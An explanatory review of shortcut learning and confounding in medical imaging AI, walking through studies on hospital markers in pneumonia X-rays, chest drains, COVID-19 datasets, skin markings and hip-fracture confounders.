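# Shortcuts and confounding in medical machine learning, and why testing one model at a time misses failures of groups of models

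## What are shortcuts and confounders in a medical model?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for a diagnosis. Most are now neural networks, which contain millions of numbers that developers adjust by running the network on thousands of images with known diagnoses. If the staff of one hospital place a metal marker in the corner of every X-ray, and that hospital has many pneumonia patients, a network can predict pneumonia well by detecting the marker. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut. It works on the data at hand because it uses a cue that accompanies the disease but is not a sign of it, and it fails where the two don't occur together. Text labels, tubes and the image style of a particular scanner can also be such cues.

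### How developers train and test a classifier

Developers begin with a collection of images, each labelled with whether the patient has the disease. The label may come from a laboratory test or a radiologist's opinion. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) used two large public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, whose labels software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. Labels can therefore be wrong, which is one reason why Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, prefer the term "reference standard" to "ground truth".

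During training, the network repeatedly computes a score for an image, and the training program compares that score with the label and shifts the network's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error. Nothing in this procedure refers to lungs or tumours, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that reduces the error.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the network's parameters on the training set, monitor progress on the validation set, and leave the test set unused until training is over. In practice, teams reuse the same data over many rounds of development, so information about the test set leaks into the model and the reported performance can become unrealistic.

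Such tests very often use prevalence and AUC. Prevalence is the share of patients in a dataset who have the disease. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

The source of the test cases also matters. An internal test uses new cases from the hospitals that supplied the training data. An external test uses cases from other hospitals. Tejani and colleagues recommend these terms and discourage "validation", which machine-learning engineers use for tuning a model and doctors may take to mean checking it against the truth. An internal test is informative about future patients only if those patients resemble the training data. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, writes that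 this assumption almost never holds in practice. Castro and colleagues point out that images from everyday clinical use come without labels to check the model against, so the failure is also hard to notice later.

### The hospital as a common cause

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and a diagnosis that holds in one dataset but may not hold in others. A small invented example shows how much a model can gain from using one.

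Suppose two hospitals each contribute chest X-rays from 1,000 patients, of whom 400 have pneumonia at hospital A and 100 at hospital B. Hospital A puts a metal marker on every film and hospital B never does. A rule that gives films with a marker a high score and films without one a low score uses no information about the lungs, but its AUC on the pooled films is 0.70. Four fifths of the pneumonia patients are at A and three fifths of the other patients are at B, so the rule ranks a random pair of one sick and one healthy patient correctly 48% of the time, incorrectly 8% of the time, and as a tie 44% of the time. Within either hospital, every film gets the same score, so the AUC drops to 0.5.

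In a causal diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first causes the second. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on dataset bias in medical imaging, uses the same convention. Here, one arrow runs from the hospital to the marker, because the hospital's working habits determine whether a film has a marker. Another runs from the hospital to the pneumonia diagnosis, because hospitals draw different patients and so have different shares of sick ones. No arrow connects the marker and the diagnosis. They are correlated only because both depend on the hospital, which makes the hospital a confounder, meaning a common cause of the cue and the diagnosis label.

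Two thought experiments confirm this interpretation. Pasting the marker onto a film from hospital B would not make the patient ill, and comparing only patients within one hospital would remove the link between the marker and pneumonia.

In the diagram, arrows run from the disease and the marker to the image, because both affect its pixels. A classifier works in the opposite direction, estimating the disease from the image, a set-up that Castro and colleagues call anticausal. Training reduces the error by using any image features that help predict the label, whether they show the state of the lungs or identify the hospital. The best-known real case is pneumonia detection across hospital systems, studied in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018).

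Confounders also make models harder to test. Kooi imagines a detector of lung nodules (small growths that can be an early sign of cancer) being tested at two sites. Site A uses only Siemens scanners and has many smokers, so it sees many nodules of a type associated with smoking. Site B uses only Philips scanners. If the detector does worse at site A, the cause could be the scanner, the type of nodule or both, and the tester can't tell which from the two sites' overall scores. The tester would have to compare results for each type of nodule on each type of scanner, and there are often too few cases for that.

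### A shortcut without a confounder

Not every shortcut comes from a common cause. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall to let the trapped air out. The drain shows up clearly on the next X-ray. In the causal diagram, the disease leads to the treatment, and the treatment leads to the drain on the X-ray, so no third factor is needed to explain why the disease and the drain appear together.

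The drain is still a poor basis for a diagnosis, because it shows that somebody has already made one. A model that depends on it will do well on patients under treatment and worse on those whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet, who would benefit most from its help. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.85 when the pneumothorax films had drains and 0.77 when they did not. Comparing patients within one hospital, which removed the link between marker and pneumonia, does not help here. An external test may not help much either, since other hospitals drain collapsed lungs too.

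The literature often uses these terms interchangeably. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, observe that machine-learning authors describe the same phenomenon as shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders or Clever Hans behaviour. In their experiment on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, they call the patient's sex the confounder, although it is the cue that a model might exploit. The looser usage matters little until someone wants to fix a model and needs to know whether there is a common cause to hold constant, which the drain example lacks.

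### What a shortcut needs

A cue can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label in the training data and the model can detect it in the image. *Data AUDIT* (2023) calls the first property utility and the second detectability. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) turns both into measurements that developers can make before they train any diagnostic model.

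Utility is the mutual information between the cue A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures in bits how uncertain the diagnosis is before anyone knows the cue. H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the cue is known. In the two-hospital example, a quarter of all patients have pneumonia, so H(Y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the marker is present reduces the uncertainty by 0.09 bits, to 0.72 bits. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust this reduction for chance and for the number of categories.

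To measure detectability, they train a separate network to predict the cue from the image and check how well its predictions match the true cue on images it was not trained on. But if the cue and the disease are correlated, the network could recognise the disease and infer the cue from it. So when the disease affects the image, they train one network on the diseased cases and another on the healthy ones.

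Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Skin colour was moderately detectable (0.42), but its utility was zero, so a model would gain nothing from it. Age had some utility (0.035) but was hard to detect (0.11). The original height of the image in pixels scored high on both utility (0.050) and detectability (0.89), even though every image had been cropped and resized to the same dimensions beforehand. Image size can stand in for the camera or the clinic, and some trace of those evidently survives the resizing. The utilities are small in absolute terms and are useful mainly for ranking cues within one dataset, since they do not compare well across datasets.

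High scores on both measures don't prove there is a problem, because real signs of disease also score high. For example, the irregular edge of a melanoma predicts the label and is visible in the image, and a good model should rely on it. Someone with medical knowledge has to review the list and decide which entries belong on it.

The two conditions also describe only the data, not what a particular model does with it. A model encodes a cue if an investigator can read the cue from the model's internal representation, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. A model uses a cue if changing the cue changes the answer, and it may encode a cue without using it.

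A model that relies on a shortcut can fail completely. Kooi describes an extreme case in which all the diseased patients were scanned on one manufacturer's machine and all the healthy patients on another's, and the machines are far easier to tell apart than the signs of disease. The model can reach perfect accuracy on the training data by identifying the machine. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance, on a test set where each manufacturer supplies half of the diseased scans and half of the healthy ones.

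### Why an internal test does not expose it

Shortcuts are easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model has in effect memorised peculiarities of its training images, so it performs poorly on new ones, even from the same hospital, and an ordinary held-out test reveals the problem. A model that relies on a shortcut passes that test, because the held-out films from hospital A also carry the marker.

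*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field much of its present vocabulary, centers on this distinction. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures indicated that the researchers intended the network to use shape. Only tests on pictures that differ systematically from the training data can show which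 rule a network has learned.

More data of the same kind does not remove shortcuts either. It makes memorising harder, but it repeats the spurious correlation, and Geirhos and colleagues note that large datasets still contain many possible shortcuts. Their explanation is roughly that a network learns the marker instead of the pneumonia because the marker is easier to learn. The most common training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Which predictors are easy to learn depends partly on the network's design. A convolutional network, the type common in image analysis, would have avoided the location rule because of how it is built.

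Some researchers don't separate overfitting from shortcut learning. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, for instance, write of "overfitting on shortcuts". The distinction still matters in practice because a good internal result is evidence against overfitting but almost no evidence against a shortcut.

The phrase "Clever Hans", which Geirhos and colleagues list among the earlier names for the problem, comes from a horse that answered arithmetic questions in front of German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people correctly concluded that no trickery was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the person asking. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He had been responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as the taps approached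 the correct number. Further demonstrations with the questioner in plain view would only have strengthened the impression that Hans could do arithmetic.

### From one model to a group

Everything so far, like most of the research, concerns one model and its own test cases. But a hospital may run several models at once, such as one that reads X-rays, one that summarises records and one that suggests treatment. Models form a group when they serve the same patients, share parts or data, or receive one another's output. The evidence on such groups is recent and limited compared with the work on single models, but the ways their errors can become connected are simple to describe.

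One connection between models is a shared cause of error. Two companies may build their products on the same foundation model, a large model that its developer pretrains on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks, or they may train on the same public collection of X-rays. Both products can then end up with the same shortcut. Models are also connected when one receives another's answers. The program that suggests treatment receives the X-ray model's diagnosis along with the rest of the file, and may repeat it regardless of the other findings. The third connection is through training data. A model's mistaken diagnosis goes into a patient's record, and some years later a developer uses that record as a training label for a new model.

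## How did hospital markers come to predict pneumonia?

The invented example of two hospitals and a metal marker closely resembles a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems and tested them at a third. As far as the researchers knew, nobody before this study had checked whether networks that read X-rays work on films from outside hospitals. Their best result came from a mixture of films from the two training hospitals, and it depended heavily on the network's ability to tell those hospitals apart. The paper is the journal version of the preprint mentioned earlier, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*.

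### Three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120 of them, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and a network of hospitals in Indiana 3,807. The prevalence of pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were older, and most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which technicians wheel to the beds of patients too ill to go to the radiology department. All of Indiana's X-rays came from outpatients.

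Zech and colleagues reproduced CheXNet, a well-known pneumonia detector built on a standard convolutional network. They put 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients in the training set, used 10% for tuning, and kept 20% for testing, so no patient appeared in more than one set. All the Indiana films served as an external test. They trained one model on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both, with these AUCs:

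| Training films | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint model had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The single-hospital models had scored about the same on their own patients, so adding the second hospital's data did little to improve detection within either hospital. The pooled score could be higher because AUC compares pairs of sick and healthy patients. In most of the pooled pairs, the sick patient came from one hospital and the healthy patient from the other, and a model can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital.

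The joint model's AUC dropped to 0.815 in Indiana. This was still the highest of the three Indiana results, so pooling may even have helped there, but the internal test had greatly overestimated how well the model would perform in Indiana.

The difference would matter in a clinic. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off on each test set so that the model caught 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. The joint model wrongly flagged 29% of the films without pneumonia in the pooled set. It wrongly flagged 55% of such films at Mount Sinai alone, and 77% at NIH and in Indiana.

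### What the hospital alone predicts

After outsiders reviewed the analysis, the researchers added a comparison that involved no image analysis. They gave every Mount Sinai film the same high score and every NIH film the same low score, which produced an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

The calculation is the same as in the invented example. Let s be the share of the sick cases that come from Mount Sinai, and h the share of the healthy cases that come from there. The rule ranks a pair correctly with probability s(1 − h), and pairs from the same hospital are ties, so:

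AUC = s(1 − h) + ½[sh + (1 − s)(1 − h)] = (1 + s − h) / 2

The test set had 8,388 films from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2%, that makes about 2,869 pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai and 265 from NIH. Mount Sinai's share of the films with pneumonia, s, is then 0.916, its share of the films without pneumonia, h, is 0.202, and the AUC is 0.857. The published AUC is slightly higher because pneumonia was a little more common in Mount Sinai's test films than in its whole collection. The accuracy figures in the paper imply a test prevalence of about 35.7% at Mount Sinai, or 2,998 cases, and 263 cases at NIH. With those counts, s is 0.919, h is 0.198, and the AUC is 0.861.

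The same counts also show where the joint model's 0.931 came from. About three quarters of all sick–healthy pairs in the pooled set have one patient from each hospital. In the other quarter, both patients come from the same hospital, and the joint model's AUCs on those pairs were 0.805 and 0.733. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, the same share as the rule that used only the hospital. All of the joint model's advantage over that rule therefore came from pairs within one hospital, where it was no better than a model trained on that hospital alone.

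Not all of that 98% can be credited to a shortcut. By the same arithmetic, the model trained only on Mount Sinai films ranked about 89% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, although its training included no NIH films and so could not have taught it that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia. A bedridden patient with pneumonia probably looks sicker on film than a typical NIH patient without it, so a model that used only the lungs might also rank many of these pairs correctly.

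### How a network can recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to test whether it could identify the hospital system a film came from. The network was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana films (95.6%).

The most obvious clue to which hospital took an image was the laterality label, a bright letter that marks the patient's left or right side. Technicians produce it by placing a small metal token at the edge of the field of view when they take the image. Hospitals use different tokens and put them in different places, so the label can identify the hospital. Heat maps, which colour an image by how much each area contributes to a network's answer, showed that the hospital classifier had learned to detect the label.

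But the network didn't need the token. The researchers divided each image into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region indicated a particular hospital. Across 100 NIH films, an average of 36 regions per film identified NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no film had fewer than 21 such regions. They suspected that the network was detecting subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images. However, a convolutional network's value for one region also depends on the pixels around it, so a token can influence regions beyond its own.

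Later experiments dealt with that problem by cropping out the tokens. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on patches from the centre of the film, using four public collections: the NIH films, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain. With a patch of only 8 by 8 pixels, a network identified the source collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 99.6% when the task was only to separate the NIH and Spanish films from the other two collections.

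Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used the same four collections. They cropped every film to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, and a network still identified the collection with 99.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 99.0% when they erased everything except the heart, the lungs and the adjoining large vessels, and 89% when the images contained only thin outlines of the organs. An outline contains no scanner texture, so some of the signature may come from the patients' build or posture. Dack and Dai raise the possibility that demographic differences contribute to such results. Covering up the markers would not remove these other signals.

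Rafferty and Rajan (2025) also trained a near-perfect classifier of a film's source. Their paper, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describes these four collections as the backbone of most recent research on chest X-ray models. Separate teams therefore often train on films with the same signatures, but none of these experiments tested whether those teams' models then learn the same shortcut.

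If a network trained to identify hospitals succeeds, that proves only that the cue is detectable. Compton and colleagues examined networks that they had trained to detect disease. A simple linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from those networks' internal representations, even for hospitals whose films were not in the networks' training data. The same representations gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. These models therefore encoded the hospital, but a different kind of experiment is needed to determine whether they used that information.

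### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues varied the link between hospital and pneumonia across five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. If a network ignored the hospital, the split should make little difference to its internal score.

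The table gives the AUCs from the study, along with the AUC calculated from the formula above for a rule that uses only the hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only rule | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

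When pneumonia cases were balanced between the hospitals, the network did equally well on internal and Indiana data. As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal AUC rose, to as high as 0.899, while the Indiana AUC fell, to as low as 0.641. The internal rise is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the number of pneumonia cases stayed the same and moving cases from one hospital to another should not make lungs easier to read.

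The fall in Indiana is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most extreme one. The published significance tests compare each cohort's internal result with its own Indiana result, but don't compare the Indiana results with one another. All four unbalanced cohorts did worse in Indiana than the balanced one, which fits the shortcut explanation. But in the most extreme cohorts, only 10 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases came from the second hospital, so the network's examples of the disease had almost no variety. That could worsen its results in Indiana even if it didn't use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

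### The link appears when someone pools the data

As in the invented example, recognising the hospital doesn't help a model predict pneumonia within Mount Sinai's films alone or within NIH's alone. The correlation between hospital and disease arose only when the researchers merged the two collections.

Adding training data from a second hospital can make a model less accurate for some patients, although collecting data from more hospitals is standard advice for making models more reliable. Using the four public collections and nine diagnostic labels, Compton and colleagues trained one model on X-rays from a single hospital and another on X-rays from that hospital and a second one. They tested both models on new X-rays from both hospitals, split into four groups: the sick and the healthy at each hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital lowered the accuracy for the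 worst-performing group, even though the test included X-rays from that hospital.

Compton and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to the hospital shortcut. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whom the shortcut would classify correctly, such as healthy patients at the hospital with little disease, and fell for those it would get wrong. Some of the drops may have a simpler cause. Adding a hospital with few cases can lower a model's scores for all patients, so that more sick patients fall below the cut-off for "sick", whichever hospital they are at. Consistent with this, the drops tended to be worse when the added hospital had a lower prevalence of disease than the first.

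Adding training data from a second hospital often made pneumonia models worse but almost always improved models for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), even though the prevalence of both conditions differed widely between hospitals. An enlarged heart is easier for a network to detect than pneumonia, so a shortcut may help less.

Pooling training data can be sensible, and it did not clearly hurt Zech's joint model, which performed about as well at each hospital as the model trained there. The problem was hidden by pooling the test data as well and reporting a single AUC.

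The link between hospital and pneumonia does not explain every failure in the study. The model trained only on NIH films dropped from 0.750 on NIH films to 0.695 on Mount Sinai films, and the one trained only on Mount Sinai films dropped from 0.802 on Mount Sinai films to 0.717 on NIH films. Neither could have learned a difference between hospitals, because each was trained on data from only one. The drops may be due to differences in patients or labels, or to cues that vary within one hospital.

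### Cues within one hospital

At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable films taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error on 6,254 test films. The researchers discovered why only when they looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the emergency films with the greyscale inverted, so air looked white instead of black. Those films also carried distinctive text giving the side of the body and noting the portable scanner.

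Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Although the department was perfectly detectable, it was almost useless for predicting pneumonia. A rule that used only the department would have an AUC of about 0.51 by the formula above, because the rates are fairly close and few of the films came from the emergency department. Zech and colleagues were more concerned about hospitals where one scanner serves intensive care and another serves outpatients, because disease rates would differ much more between those groups.

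In a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech examined a network trained only on NIH films and found signs that it used such cues. The network gave one film a 5% probability of pneumonia, which put it in the top few percent of a collection where the average was 1.2%. The ranking was reasonable, but the heat map showed that suspicious areas in the lower right lung lowered the score and the bottom edges of the picture raised it most. On another film, the word "PORTABLE" and the laterality marker raised the score. To detect enlarged hearts, the network used the heart as well as these labels. The post shows only a handful of films, and the NIH collection doesn't record which films came from portable machines, so Zech could not measure how much the label contributed overall.

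Like the chest drain, the portable label could remain predictive at other hospitals, because doctors everywhere order bedside X-rays for very sick patients. An external test might therefore miss a model's reliance on the label.

Two later studies support the idea that networks use details of this kind. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained to make predictions that do not depend on whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. It did better than a standard model on X-rays from an outside hospital, which suggests the standard model had used the beam's direction. The other study used X-rays of the arm. Its heat maps, reproduced in Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021), highlighted the laterality labels and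 the technicians' initials. After the researchers covered the labels with a black box, the heat maps highlighted the bones instead. Heat maps are imprecise, but this change suggests the network had been using the labels.

### Thirty-nine cases and three ways of labelling

One limit that Zech and colleagues name is that Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, which makes every AUC there imprecise. The joint model's AUC was 0.815, with an interval from 0.745 to 0.885. They describe the single-hospital models as performing comparably in Indiana and internally, but with so few cases, a real decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

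A deeper problem is that the three sources labelled their films differently. In Indiana, people read the radiologists' reports and assigned the diagnoses. NIH used software with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the researchers trained a program on 405 reports that they had labelled by hand. According to the preprint, when tested on 122 held-back reports, the program found 34 of the 41 pneumonia reports and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81. It followed a looser standard than the other two, counting a film as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

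Mount Sinai's 34.2% therefore reflects both sicker patients and looser labelling, in unknown proportions. Recognising Mount Sinai helps a network in training either way, because it is trained to match the labels. The difference matters when correcting the model. If the patients are sicker, the hospital is real evidence about their risk, though no substitute for reading the film. But the network is learning a quirk of the labelling software if the labels are looser.

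Rafferty and Rajan give an example of an outright labelling error. A radiologist's report in the Boston collection concludes that nothing on the film suggests pneumonia, but the labelling program marked the film as showing pneumonia.

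## Which other artefacts have misled medical models?

In 2020, many research groups published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so the groups often took them from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. The hospitals that Zech and colleagues had studied differed in how common pneumonia was, but in many of the COVID-19 datasets one source contained every case and the other none, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

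### One source for the sick and another for the healthy

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays to find out what it had learned. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19, from 262 patients, came from a public collection that gathers images from journal figures and websites. The X-rays without COVID-19 were the 112,120 NIH images. The model did well on new X-rays from these two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

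A model trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on test films from the same dataset and badly on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues had expected few spurious correlations in the Spanish data, because one research team had published both the 1,596 images with COVID-19 and the 96,270 without, and all of them came from the same region. But the films without COVID-19 came from a single hospital and those with it from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

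The researchers tested two other explanations for the drop. The first was that complex networks might be especially prone to learning confounders, but simpler models did no better on outside films. The second was that the disease might be easier to see in journal figures than in films of patients diagnosed by a laboratory test. To test this, the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, and the drop remained.

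Heat maps highlighted the laterality markers, whose style differed between the sources. To check whether the model used them, the researchers swapped the markers between one film with COVID-19 and one without. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative film, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive film, dividing them by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each film. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative film's score more.

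Patients' shoulders also tended to sit higher in the frame in the COVID-19 films. Moving the shoulders in one negative film to its top corners multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. Both experiments show that the model used these cues, but so few films can't show how much its overall accuracy depended on them.

Some cues also carried over to the new hospitals. The difference in shoulder position was in the same direction in both datasets, and networks trained to identify a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam could also do so on X-rays from the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the model's performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared at new hospitals and shortcuts could explain part of the rest. The role of shortcuts in the remaining half is less certain, because for sex and beam direction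 they showed that a network can read the cue, but not that the COVID-19 model relied on it.

### What doctors leave in the picture

Shortcuts can also come from ordinary medical care. The standard example for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is the chest drain used to treat it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist looked through the mistakes of a copy of CheXNet that Zech had trained on the NIH films. Many of the collapsed lungs that the model missed were on films without a drain. A radiologist then labelled the test films by whether they showed a drain.

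Eighty percent of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without, compared with a published overall AUC of 0.87. When it flagged a film, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% if there was not. Because most of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the overall AUC mostly measured performance on patients already under treatment.

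These three AUCs are not quite consistent. If all the comparisons had used the same films without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, or 0.91. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is too large for this to matter much. More importantly, the drain may not explain the whole gap, because doctors tend to drain larger collapses, which may be easier to see anyway. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared different patients with and without drains, and did not test the same film with its drain erased.

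The general problem is called hidden stratification. A diagnosis covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and a good average hides poor results on one kind. A shortcut is only one possible cause. A hip-fracture detector from the Royal Adelaide Hospital found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures. Subtle fractures are rare and hard to see, which is enough to explain the gap without a misleading cue.

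Later researchers have focused on subgroups that are harder to identify than patients with a drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) covers cases where the patient information needed to define the groups is incomplete or missing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) covers properties of the image signal that clinical records do not list. A radiologist can see a drain on an X-ray but might never notice a slight difference in image processing.

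In dermatology, the misleading artefact is often ink from the violet marker that surgeons use to draw around a suspicious mole, which then appears in photographs. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, using three sets of images of 130 lesions each and a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reports that the ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, which significantly lowered the network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly clears.

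Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training. They advise doctors to avoid skin markings in images meant for such a network. In these studies, models miss pneumothorax in patients without a drain, but raise false alarms for people with harmless moles and ink on their skin.

Rulers in skin images raise the same concern. Physician's Weekly describes an experiment on a commercial network trained with more than 150,000 images. The researchers took images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, and digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to make seven image sets. Only the scale bar differed between versions of an image, so any change in the network's output must have come from the bar.

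### Scanners, schedules and broken hips

Unlike drains and ink, hospital routine can affect an image in ways that people can't see. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found such effects in 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. The researchers trained models to predict the fracture and 19 other variables from the image alone. Five of these variables described the patient, such as age or a recent fall, and 14 described the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the technician and the day of the week.

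All 20 models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself. Most of the other variables were associated with fractures. For instance, doctors who strongly suspect a broken hip are likely to mark the order as a priority, and an emergency department may use its own scanner.

To find out how much the fracture model depended on these associations, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set but not the model. They kept all 207 test films with fractures and chose a similar number without fractures from patients who resembled the fracture patients. If recent falls and urgent orders were equally common in both groups, for example, recognising them no longer helped the model identify fractures.

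| How the researchers chose the films without fractures | AUC of the fracture model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched for all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched for patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). A separate model that used only the hospital variables, without X-rays, had an AUC of 0.89 on the original test set, compared with 0.78 for the image model. Adding the image to those variables did not improve performance.

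The same test gave a very different result for the Royal Adelaide detector. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random sample and a matched one, although fewer variables were available for matching. Hip X-rays evidently contain enough information to find most fractures. Badgeley's model may have missed this information partly because it shrank each film to 299 by 299 pixels and described it with features learned from everyday photographs, which may be too coarse for a thin fracture line. Badgeley's study shows that a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.78 can owe nearly all of that performance to associations of this kind, but not that such models generally do.

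Such a model can also lead doctors to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has had a fall, and the model gives a high score because the film resembles those of patients who have fallen. A doctor who sees the score and knows about the fall will count the fall twice. In a simulation, the researchers first treated the image score and the patient's data as independent evidence, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A model trained on both together, which could allow for the overlap, reached 0.86. The loss is small, but the same double counting would occur if another program took the doctor's place.

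### When a model can read a patient's race or sex

*AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can also identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, where radiologists would not expect to find it. This caused concern because a model could treat patients differently by race without anyone noticing. If doctors had underdiagnosed a disease in one group, for example, the training labels would contain that error, and a model could reproduce it by recognising the group.

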